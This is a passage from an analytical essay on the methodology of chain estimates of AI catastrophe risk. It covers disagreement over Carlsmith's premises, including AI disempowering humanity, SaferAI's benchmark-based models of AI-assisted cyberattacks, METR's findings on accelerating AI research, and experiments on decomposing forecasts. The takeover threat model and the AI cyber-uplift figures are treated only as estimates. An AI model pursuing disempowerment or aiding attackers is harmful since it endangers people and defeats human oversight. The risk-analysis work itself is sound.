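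For this comparison he fixed each step's probability at its arithmetic mean, and he noted that sampling them instead would have made no difference. The essay therefore started from 9.8 percent, close to the arithmetic mean in his first study and far above that study's headline figure of 1.6 percent.

The spread of the dates did affect the mean. Respondents' median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and their median date for a solution was 2060, so a model that used only those medians would always put the catastrophe first. But about a fifth of respondents expected the solution first, and drawing dates from individual answers allowed for that. Spread doesn't change the mean of a product of independent steps, but it can change the chance that one event comes before another.

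The size of the reduction is less certain. Bates assumed that a solution arrives all at once and removes the risk completely. Some respondents may also have allowed for a timely solution in their original probabilities, in which case the model counted it twice. Much of the probability moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war or permanent totalitarian rule, so humanity's overall prospects improved by less than the reduction.

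### Where the reviewers disagree

In a public table of reviews of Carlsmith's report, nine reviewers gave an exact number for each of the six premises. We can use the differences between their numbers as a rough measure of how uncertain each premise is. The most sceptical reviewer gave 0.1 percent for premise 3 and 0.5 percent for premise 5, so we show the calculation with and without those answers. The variance shares assume that the steps are independent, and some don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

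| Premise | Range of answers | Log spread, all nine | Variance share, all nine | Log spread, without the sceptic | Variance share, without the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 25–90% | 0.44 | 2% | 0.46 | 15% |
| 2. Incentives | 20–90% | 0.48 | 3% | 0.24 | 4% |
| 3. Difficulty of making AI safe | 0.1–80% | 2.16 | 56% | 0.56 | 22% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 10–90% | 0.70 | 6% | 0.72 | 36% |
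| 5. Disempowerment | 0.5–95% | 1.64 | 32% | 0.55 | 21% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 50–98% | 0.22 | 1% | 0.23 | 4% |

The reviewers agreed more closely on premise 6 than on premise 1, because most of them gave premise 6 a probability close to 1. This is despite trends being more informative about premise 1 than about any other premise. The log spread for premise 1 rises to 0.68 if we count everyone in the table who gave an exact figure for it, including someone who said 10 percent but skipped premise 6. The reviewers wrote before METR's measurements existed, so they might agree more closely now that better data exist.

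Even complete agreement on premise 1 would have narrowed the spread of the total only slightly. With the sceptic excluded, it would have reduced the log spread from 1.21 to 1.12. Premises 3, 4 and 5 account for more than three-quarters of the variance with or without the sceptic, although their order depends on whether the sceptic is included.

These figures also let us repeat the tests of Bates's method on a separate group:

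| Summary of the reviewers' products | All nine | Without the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Median | 3.5% | 6.3% |
| Geometric mean | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Arithmetic mean after shuffling | 5.6% | 7.8% |

One sceptic among the nine reviewers lowers the geometric mean by a factor of four but hardly changes the arithmetic mean. Shuffling the answers among reviewers halves the arithmetic mean, much as it did in Bates's survey, because reviewers who gave high answers to some premises tended to give high answers to others. Without the sceptic, the squared log spread of the reviewers' actual products is 3.0, about twice the 1.46 that independent answers would give.

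### The superforecasters' numbers

In October 2023 Carlsmith published another set of answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The company Good Judgment had asked superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, to review his report. They answered alone in 2022, then discussed the questions and gave final answers in May 2023.

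| Premise | Superforecasters' median | Nine reviewers' median |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 80% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | 90% | 80% |
| 3. Difficulty of making AI safe | 58% | 65% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 25% | 63% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 5% | 50% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 40% | 90% |
| Product of the medians | 0.2% | 9.6% |

The two groups nearly agree on the first half of the chain. The superforecasters' medians for premises 1 to 3 multiply to 42 percent, and the reviewers' to 34 percent. For premises 4 to 6, the products are 0.5 percent and 28 percent, which differ by a factor of 57. Better forecasts of AI progress would not settle this disagreement, because the superforecasters already considered advanced AI more likely than the reviewers did.

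Multiplying a group's median for each step also may not give its median for the whole chain, because different people can be in the middle on different questions. The superforecasters' median for the whole chain was 1 percent, five times the product of their medians. The product of the nine reviewers' medians is 9.6 percent, higher than the 3.5 percent median of their individual products.

Carlsmith moved his estimates somewhat towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments had not persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust good forecasters on questions so far in the future. He was least willing to defer on premise 6, which he considers largely a matter of ethics.

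### Why disagreement is only a proxy for uncertainty

People can disagree because they understand a question differently. One superforecaster gave two sets of answers, based on two definitions of "strategic awareness". The group as a whole gave 80 percent to premise 1 but only 40 percent to the arrival of artificial general intelligence by 2070. Carlsmith notes that the two questions use different definitions, but doubts that this explains so large a gap.

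Agreement can be equally misleading, because models can give more similar answers while expressing more uncertainty. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the standard deviation between models' answers was 5.5 percentage points for the older half of the models and 3.4 for the newer half, yet the newer models also gave higher upper bounds for the risk.

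A survey that collects a single probability from each person also doesn't measure how uncertain each person is. One of Bates's readers imagined someone who thinks humanity's survival depends on a coin toss in 2040, and someone else who thinks AI safety is either so easy that survival is 99 percent likely or so hard that it is 1 percent likely. If the second person considers those two cases equally likely, both people will answer 50 percent. A group of people like the first would therefore produce the same survey distribution as a group like the second, although only the second group believes that we live in either a safe world or a dangerous one. Bates's 51 percent describes combinations of survey answers, and it is the chance of living in a low-risk world only if differences between people match differences between possible worlds.

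### Whether the spread matters for a decision

For a single bet, the spread is irrelevant once we know the mean. If there is a 40 percent chance that a candidate's probability of winning is 70 percent, and a 60 percent chance that it is 45 percent, the candidate's overall probability is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.45, or 55 percent. Someone certain that the probability is 55 percent should accept the same bets.

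*The irrelevance of inference* (Claxton, 1999) makes a well-known version of this argument in health economics. It proposes that a health service should adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, however uncertain that benefit is, because waiting for statistical significance would mean giving patients the option that currently looks worse. By the same reasoning, a government that must decide today whether to pay for a safeguard against AI should compare its cost with the mean risk, even if the actual risk is probably lower.

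The spread matters when we can learn something before deciding again. Bates gave the example of a house with about a 10 percent chance of fire each year. A builder tells the owner that the chance is 50 percent if a certain Smith did the wiring and 1 percent if he did not. For the average to be 10 percent, there must be about an 18 percent chance that Smith did it. The fair premium for the first year's insurance doesn't change. But after a year without a fire, the estimated risk for the next year falls to 6 percent, and after a fire it rises to 46 percent. If the owner had known for certain that the risk was 10 percent, neither outcome would have changed the estimate. The owner can also learn more by finding out who did the wiring.

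This works because the builder named a fact that the owner could check. Without such a fact, we can split any risk into hypothetical cases. A 10 percent risk could be split into an even chance of being 9.9 or 10.1 percent, or an even chance of being 1 or 19 percent, and we would make the same first bet either way. Splitting the risk helps only if we can find out which case we are in, or act differently in each.

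Whether to act and whether to investigate are thus separate questions, a distinction also made in *Bayesian value-of-information analysis*, which applied it to a model of Alzheimer's disease. Information has value when it might change a decision. Suppose a safeguard would completely prevent the catastrophe in the four-step example, and costs 1 percent of what the catastrophe would destroy. The mean risk is 1.4 percent, so the safeguard is worth buying. If research could first establish the exact value of some steps, the buyer might discover that the risk was below 1 percent and save the money:

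| Steps that research establishes exactly | Chance that the estimate falls below 1% | Value of the research, as a share of the safeguard's price |
|---|---|---|
| Both grounded steps | 1.4% | Less than 0.1% |
| One opinion step | 50% | 21% |
| All four steps | 61% | 34% |

Research is most valuable on the most uncertain step, but only if it can reduce that uncertainty. For AI, Bates thought the best question to study was whether an AI with some power could go on to disempower humanity. The answer to that question clearly separated his low-risk worlds from his high-risk ones, and it accounted for almost all of the difference between his experts and the other respondents. The gap between the superforecasters' 5 percent and the reviewers' 50 percent also suggests focusing on this step.

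Nobody can observe that step in advance, so researchers need questions that can be answered sooner and whose answers would change the estimate. One team interviewed experts to find such questions, then asked eight forecasters how much each possible answer would change their probability of human extinction from AI by 2100. The interview questions that would be settled by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

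## How much opinion is needed to turn data into a step

Research can improve a chain estimate only by measuring something, and researchers can seldom directly measure the probability that a step requires. Valve tests come close, because the failure rate in 900 tests is a good estimate of the chance that the valve will fail when it is needed. But an AI model that solves 55 percent of the exercises in a hacking test does not give a criminal a 55 percent chance of succeeding in a real attack. Somebody has to decide what the score implies about that chance. This opinion, which turns a measurement into the probability that a step requires, is called a mapping judgement.

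A step of this kind has two sources of error, the measurement and its interpretation. If the two errors are independent, their squared spreads on a log scale add, and better testing reduces only the measurement error.

### The same score, two opinions

In a pilot study for the nonprofit SaferAI, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) examined a single mapping judgement. They chose the step of a cyberattack on a large company in which a criminal group, having deceived an employee by email, tries to create and install malware. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25 percent.

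The data came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises that records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. Murray and colleagues named an exercise, asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that it was the hardest one an AI model could solve, and asked for the criminals' chance of success with that model's help. The experts discussed their answers in two separate groups and then revised them. The table gives the average final answers of the five experts who answered for all four of these exercises:

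| Fastest human time for the hardest exercise the AI can solve | Group A (three experts) | Group B (two experts) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 26% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 123 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 58% | 33% |

The question stipulated the score, so nobody could disagree about it. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B replied that the exercises are isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems. It added that few people know how to use a model well.

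The five individual answers in the last row have a log spread of about 0.3, three times that of each grounded step in the four-step example. None of this spread comes from measurement error. The disagreement about AI's contribution is even larger, with one group estimating that the model would add 33 percentage points to the criminals' chance and the other estimating 8. Five people are a very small sample, and discussion drew the members of each group together, so the table may in effect contain only two opinions. Murray and colleagues concluded that more exercises of this type would not help. They recommended tests that more closely resemble real attacks, such as trials that compare people's performance with and without AI.

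### What goes into SaferAI's nine models

In December 2025 the organisation published a much larger exercise. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from email fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. For each one, they estimated the expected damage per year as a product of four factors:

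number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself estimated from a chain of steps, which come from MITRE ATT&CK. This public catalogue sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or moving between its computers.

The baseline, which describes attacks without useful AI, is the part of the model closest to measured data, but it still contains a good deal of opinion. It draws on incident reports and on statistics from police forces, government agencies and security companies. These records have large gaps because attackers publicise their successes and victims often conceal breaches, so the data rarely show how often a particular step fails. Sources also give widely different values for the same statistic. One specialist reviewed each baseline model, and Murray and colleagues usually accepted the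 specialist's proposed changes.

Murray and colleagues took their measurements of AI from two benchmarks, which they selected from 24. They used Cybench for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools. For factors that involve breaking into working systems, they used BountyBench, a collection of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the nine attacks begin with deception. Murray and colleagues assumed that technical scores also give some indication of that ability.

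Murray and colleagues then had to express each score as the hardest task that a model can solve. BountyBench has no reliable ranking by difficulty, so they had an AI model rank its 47 tasks in four different ways, merged the four lists and asked an expert to check part of the result. The best system they knew of used OpenAI's o3 model and had found the flaws in five tasks, which ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including the next would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to find the first 14 flaws, although it had found only two of them.

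Other rules would have put the system at very different positions, 5 if the study had counted its successes and 41 if it had taken its hardest success. The human experts had not assessed task 14, so for them the study substituted a flaw in the program LibreChat. The text gives the flaw's position as 13, but the study's table lists it at 16, which is beyond the limit. Applied strictly, the rule would have selected the task at position 3. Murray and colleagues call the procedure imperfect. Their translation of Cybench scores depended less on the choice of method, since three methods led to the same exercise or a neighbouring one.

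### How nine experts supplied the numbers

Murray and colleagues then asked 43 cybersecurity experts to make the largest mapping judgement, and nine agreed. They had to estimate how AI would change one of the nine models, which describes ransomware attacks on small companies, where criminals encrypt or steal a company's data and demand payment. The model had ten factors and the study used five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to consider 50 cases. For each case, the expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and revised them.

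The experts' discussion shows that some factors are far removed from what any benchmark measures. On the number of attackers, some experts argued that the main obstacle to joining a ransomware operation is not technical. The criminal group LockBit, for example, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. On the chance of getting paid, the experts disagreed about whether a model that is good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom, and many found it hard to conclude anything from the benchmark.

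The experts also differed in how they expressed doubt. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's has a reason to give a wide range. Murray and colleagues measured how closely the width of each expert's range followed that distance, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and got values from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

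Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no verifiable data connect a benchmark score to a change in any of these factors. The score determines which case the experts imagine, and the experts supply the number themselves. Murray and colleagues add another opinion by assuming that attackers have full access to the model's dangerous abilities, which sets the chance of getting past a developer's safeguards at exactly 1.

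### Experts simulated by a model

Nine people needed weeks for one scenario, so Murray and colleagues used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight. They instructed it to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. To test the method, they also ran it on the ransomware scenario and compared the results with the human panel's.

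The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15 percent. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human panel's estimate of how much AI multiplies the total risk was much larger than the simulated experts', in some cases more than ten times as large.

Moderate differences can produce a gap of that size when they are multiplied together. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were each 54 percent lower than the humans' estimates, the product would be about a tenth as large, even with identical probabilities. The humans' ranges also had long upper tails, which raised their mean. Agreement on the probabilities is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because probabilities cannot exceed 1 and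 quantities can.

Murray and colleagues combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, with one randomly chosen expert supplying all the ranges for each run. For quantities, they used a distribution called PERT, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is:

(a + 4m + b) / 6

This formula helps explain a strange result. AI available in October 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios but lowered it in two, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated experts, current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Their estimates also tended to replace the baseline's wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. Suppose the baseline for the damage from an attack runs from 1 to 20 with a most likely value of 2, which gives a mean of 4.8. If the estimate with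 AI runs from 1 to 4 with the same most likely value, the mean is 2.2, less than half the baseline. Some of the apparent reduction in risk may therefore come from the shape of the ranges a model produces.

The human panel's uncertainty grew with the AI's assumed ability. Its results had the longest tails for an AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks, which nobody had seen at the time. The simulated experts' results showed no such pattern and were least spread out for the AI of October 2025. The human pattern is more sensible, because experts can infer less from current tools about tools that are far more capable. An accurate measurement of AI progress can therefore leave a step's probability less certain than before, if it shows that AI has become more capable.

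### A chain without a dominant factor

Murray and colleagues also measured how much each of the four factors contributed to the spread of the total. They used Borgonovo's delta, which is how far the distribution of total damage shifts, on average, when the value of one factor becomes known. It has much the same purpose as a variance share but takes the whole distribution into account. No single factor explained the spread in any of the nine models, and all four contributed to a similar degree.

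One badly supported factor therefore does not always dominate the uncertainty in a product. The origin of life does so in the Drake equation because its log spread is many times larger than that of any other factor. In SaferAI's models, every factor went through a similar kind of mapping judgement, so it is unsurprising that they are all uncertain. If four independent factors have equal log spreads, each contributes 25 percent of the variance, and learning one exactly would reduce the total log spread by only 13 percent, so an analyst can't fix such a chain by finding the weakest factor.

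The method may partly explain why the uncertainty is evenly divided among the factors. The chance of success counts as one factor, although it combines up to 14 steps. Each run takes all its values from one expert, so learning one factor also gives a clue about which expert it was, and so about the other factors. Eight of the nine models rely entirely on simulated experts, who disagreed less than people did. Among the human experts, estimates of quantities varied much more than estimates of probabilities. The result refutes the claim that one factor must dominate, but it is weak evidence that real uncertainty about cyberattacks is evenly divided.

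### What has happened to the benchmarks since

Murray and colleagues ran their simulations with the best AI scores available in October 2025. The best Cybench score came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55 percent of the exercises it attempted. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview solved every exercise on every attempt, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. The BountyBench score, which came from o3, is probably out of date too. Murray and colleagues warned that the public leaderboard did not yet include newer models, so they had probably underestimated what current AI could do.

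Experts in the pilot study thought that a model able to solve the hardest Cybench exercises would raise the criminals' chance from 25 percent to between 40 and 65 percent. Such models now exist and their scores are known precisely, but the range is no narrower because it came from disagreement about what the scores mean.

A perfect score also makes a benchmark less useful as an input. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, observed that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored close to the maximum on many of the tests people first used to compare them. Those tests therefore did not show that the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at turning software flaws into working attacks. A mapping based on such a test would give both models the same probability. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the wider problem that fixed exercises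 no longer capture how the best models behave in realistic settings. Analysts can switch to harder benchmarks, but experts then have to judge how the new scores map to probabilities.

Cybercrime offers a way to check those judgements afterwards. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts AI will multiply annual damage by ten and the damage figures barely change, something in the model is wrong. The check is imperfect because defenders may also have improved, and the SaferAI models leave out their response. But the later steps of Carlsmith's chain can't be checked even this well, because they produce no annual figures.

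### Judgement in measured trends

Trends can involve judgement too, although they look more objective than expert panels because the data seem to supply the curve. METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI models can complete half the time, depends on several judgements. Of the 31 tasks in its latest set that take a person eight hours or more, METR (2026) timed people on only five and estimated the rest. METR (2026) also acknowledged, in a note on the measure's limitations, that different conventions for timing people could change the result by a factor of more than 1.25.

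The length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 131 days, so an uncertainty of a factor of 1.25 corresponds to only about six weeks of progress. The choice of threshold matters far more. One forecaster may think that AI could run a research project once it can complete tasks that take a person a month, while another may set the threshold at tasks that take a year. Those thresholds differ by a factor of 12, or about 15 months of progress at the same rate.

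The choice of period matters too. METR's original trend, which covered 2019 to 2025, had a doubling time of about seven months. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes nearly four years. At the rate METR has measured since 2023, it takes less than two and a half. A forecaster must judge which rate will continue, because the fit to past data cannot determine it.

Trends in AI have also broken repeatedly. In November 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. It later revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, The Decoder reported. The institute's tests had become too easy for them, so it was unclear whether a new trend had begun or progress had jumped once. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures around 2024, when companies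 introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. Persuasion and long-term strategy, which matter for several of Carlsmith's premises, are such tasks.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed recent study of a trend break is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

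The figure comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main analysis gave a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or 3. The confidence interval leaves out some of the uncertainty because it assumes one method of analysis.

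The shape of the curve is also open to argument. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different trend lines. A sudden jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the points quite well. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not necessarily against a jump combined with a smaller acceleration.

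These differences matter because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold at twice the old rate. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI's automation of that research is plausibly the cause. She thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the company's models of mid-July had crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, but it based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on observations of current ones. The decision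 required judgement because an estimate of 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't settle whether the true value is above or below 2.

Cotra's next inference needs more opinion. She asks how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers for overall progress to double. Computing power also contributes to progress, so she estimates that the discovery of better methods must have sped up two- to threefold. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important to discovery, which means labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. If labour had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the answer would be about three- to fivefold, and with a weight of 0.3 it would be about ten- to fortyfold. Cotra settles on perhaps tenfold, after allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally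 report about twelvefold, but calls her own figure very uncertain.

What the trend implies for the future depends on its cause. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's also doubled once, in late 2025. The same training methods may simply have taken effect later at Anthropic, in which case progress would continue at the new rate without accelerating further. But if the cause is AI's own contribution to research, better models could speed up the work that produces the next ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear.

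The two explanations fit much of the same past data, but their predictions soon differ. If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate, the next three years will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again in both the second and third years, the same period will bring 14 years' worth. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, although other factors probably helped to start it. Anthropic redacted the reasons for that guess, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outside forecasters cannot check the judgement their extrapolation depends on.

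## What experiments show about splitting an estimate into parts

In a chain estimate, a forecaster makes several judgements instead of one. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether this makes people more accurate, mostly with quantities that can be looked up.

### Ten questions from an almanac

For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper in Oregon and collected 1,078 estimates of quantities such as the number of US presidents and the size of a wheat harvest. Some people, chosen at random, guessed each quantity directly. The others estimated several factors whose product gave the answer. MacGregor and Armstrong measured accuracy with an error ratio, which divides the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10.

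| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split | Effect of splitting on the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 times smaller |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 times larger |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 | 9.6 times larger |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 1.9 times larger |
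| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 | 20 times smaller |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 | 1.4 times larger |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 | 1.3 times smaller |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 | 50 times smaller |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 | 1.7 times smaller |
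| Bushels of wheat produced per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 | 6.6 times smaller |

MacGregor and Armstrong had predicted that splitting would help with very large, unfamiliar numbers, because people have no intuitive sense of their size. For example, an earlier paper of Armstrong's misprinted 66.5 million as 66.5 billion, and other researchers quoted the figure without noticing the error.

Splitting improved the answers for five of the six largest quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong put the median reduction in the error ratio at 19.78 and call it roughly a 20-fold improvement, but they got this number by subtracting one ratio from the other (for the area of the US, 33.9 minus 1.7). If we divide instead, as in the last column of the table, the median improvement is about fourfold.

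Even that depends heavily on one question, which asks for the area of the US. The answer has seven digits, and MacGregor and Armstrong at first counted only numbers with more than seven digits as extreme. They lowered the limit to seven after reanalysing older studies. Without this question, the median improvement is a factor of 1.7.

For the four smaller quantities, splitting made three answers worse and increased the error by a median factor of about 1.5. The older studies found a similar contrast. In one, splitting reduced the typical error ratio from 99 to 3 for six large and uncertain quantities, but raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 for five smaller quantities on which people largely agreed.

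Splitting also did little to correct overconfidence. People who guessed directly expected 39 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, but only 11 percent were. People who estimated the parts expected 33 percent to be that close, and 9 percent were. Splitting narrowed the gap slightly, but only by making people less confident.

### Why splitting failed for Argentine immigrants

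The middle half of the direct guesses for Argentine immigration ran from about 2,000 to 20,000 a year, and the true value was 2,800. When people estimated the parts instead, the middle half of the resulting estimates ran from about 4,000 to 550,000, so at least three-quarters of those estimates were too high.

MacGregor and Armstrong give three conditions for splitting to work. The whole must be hard to estimate, the parts must have smaller proportional errors than the whole, and the errors in the parts must not be strongly positively correlated. For Argentine immigration, people disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so the parts were no easier to estimate. The errors in the parts were not independent either. If they had been, it would have taken between four and five parts this uncertain to widen the range as much as it widened here.

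The wheat question met all three conditions. The highest quarter of the direct guesses were at least 2,000 times as high as the lowest quarter, compared with at least eight times for the estimates built from parts.

MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommend testing a split before relying on it. An analyst asks one small group to estimate the whole quantity directly and another to estimate the parts, and keeps the direct estimate if its range is narrower.

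### How random errors combine

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988), in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, studied the same problem mathematically for probabilities. They used a model from psychological measurement in which an answer contains a random error that could differ if somebody asked again. They derived the error in the combined answer from the errors in the parts, and compared it with the error in a direct answer.

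A simple case shows how this works. Suppose we want the probability that a football team wins, and its best striker may be injured. Let q be the probability that she plays, a the team's chance of winning with her, and b its chance without her. Then:

P(win) = q × a + (1 − q) × b

If the three answers have independent random errors with standard deviations s_q, s_a and s_b, the squared error of the result is approximately:

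(a − b)² × s_q² + q² × s_a² + (1 − q)² × s_b²

The more the striker affects the result, the more an error in q matters. Errors in a and b partly cancel because the formula averages them. Suppose every answer, including a direct one, has a random error of 10 percentage points. If q is 50 percent, a is 60 percent and b is 40 percent, the combined answer has an error of about 7 points. If the striker matters much more, with a at 90 percent and b at 10 percent, the error is about 11 points and the direct answer is better.

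A chain estimate multiplies its steps rather than averaging in this way. If catastrophe by a given route is impossible unless the step q happens, then b is zero and the estimate is q × a. When errors are independent, the squared log spreads of the steps add, so six equally uncertain steps beat a direct guess with a log spread of 0.8 only if each has a log spread below 0.33. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 0.17.

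This also shows, in theory, how much knowing some parts helps. If measurements fixed two of the six steps exactly and errors were independent, the other four could each have a log spread of up to 0.40 instead of 0.33. Knowing a third of the chain would therefore allow the remaining guesses to be only slightly less precise. The calculation covers only random error, so a consistent bias could still make the total wrong.

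### Probabilities that people can check

Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996) later tested splits of the averaging kind in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*. They gave graduate business students 32 general knowledge questions. For some answers, the students judged the probability directly. For others, they judged conditional probabilities based on a related event, and a formula combined them. The combined answers changed less when the students repeated the questionnaire and were more accurate on a quadratic scoring rule.

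Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to random errors cancelling out and partly to fewer overly extreme probabilities. An average of two probabilities lies between them, so averaging moderates extreme opinions, whereas multiplying several probabilities gives a result lower than any of them and can turn moderate judgments into an extreme answer. Their result is therefore good evidence for splitting a question into alternative cases, but it doesn't directly support multiplying a long chain.

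Splitting an estimate also helps when people can see the parts in the data. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes a 1990 program by Edmundson that guided people to identify the trend and seasonal pattern in a series of past figures before forecasting the next ones. Their forecasts were significantly better than unaided ones and about as good as those of statistical methods. A forum post, *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, quotes a 2006 review that found few other controlled comparisons, and points out that a time series is very different from a set of multiplied probabilities.

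People don't reliably reconcile a direct estimate with their estimates of its parts, even for a single real event. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) asked 96 people in April 2019 how likely each of three events was within 30 days. One was Theresa May calling an election. For that event, participants first estimated the probability directly, then estimated what chance of success May would require before calling an election and what chance she would think she had. Anyone who put the second chance above the first should have expected her to call one, yet nearly 64 percent of participants contradicted themselves in this way at least once. When asked the original question again, most kept their first answer.

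### Tests with AI forecasters

AI models can answer hundreds of questions in many formats, so researchers can now run comparisons that would exhaust a human panel. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models from 2024, using 100 questions about real events. Some prompts told the model to split the event into parts, split the time period, or make a rough Fermi-style calculation. Each of these changed the Brier score (lower is better) by less than 0.01, and none of the changes was statistically significant. A prompt to reason with Bayes' rule made forecasts significantly worse.

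Later systems have done better by combining the split with research. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) gave a model 500 questions about events in late 2025. In one version, another model first researched and forecast three to five smaller questions related to each one. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, and the new version was better in 94.4 percent of random resamples of the data. But the model also received extra research, most of it from two days later, so the gain may have come from that information. The model read the smaller forecasts as background and did not multiply them.

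The closest test of a mixed estimate is in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026). In it, AI agents calculated a base probability from a quantitative model where one was available, such as a model of stock returns. The agents then looked for relevant facts outside that model and judged how much each should change the odds. For example, a base probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4. If the agent judges that some news is twice as likely when the event is going to happen as when it is not, the odds double to 2 to 4, a probability of 33 percent.

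With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, this method reduced the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the betting site Polymarket and from 0.103 to 0.087 on questions from Kalshi, another betting site. Both scores were better than those of the market prices at the time. In every comparison Cao and colleagues report, the calculated base with judged adjustments did better than the base alone, so the judgments added useful information. The comparison with ordinary agents is harder to interpret, because the method also directed the search for evidence and made the agents check for double counting.

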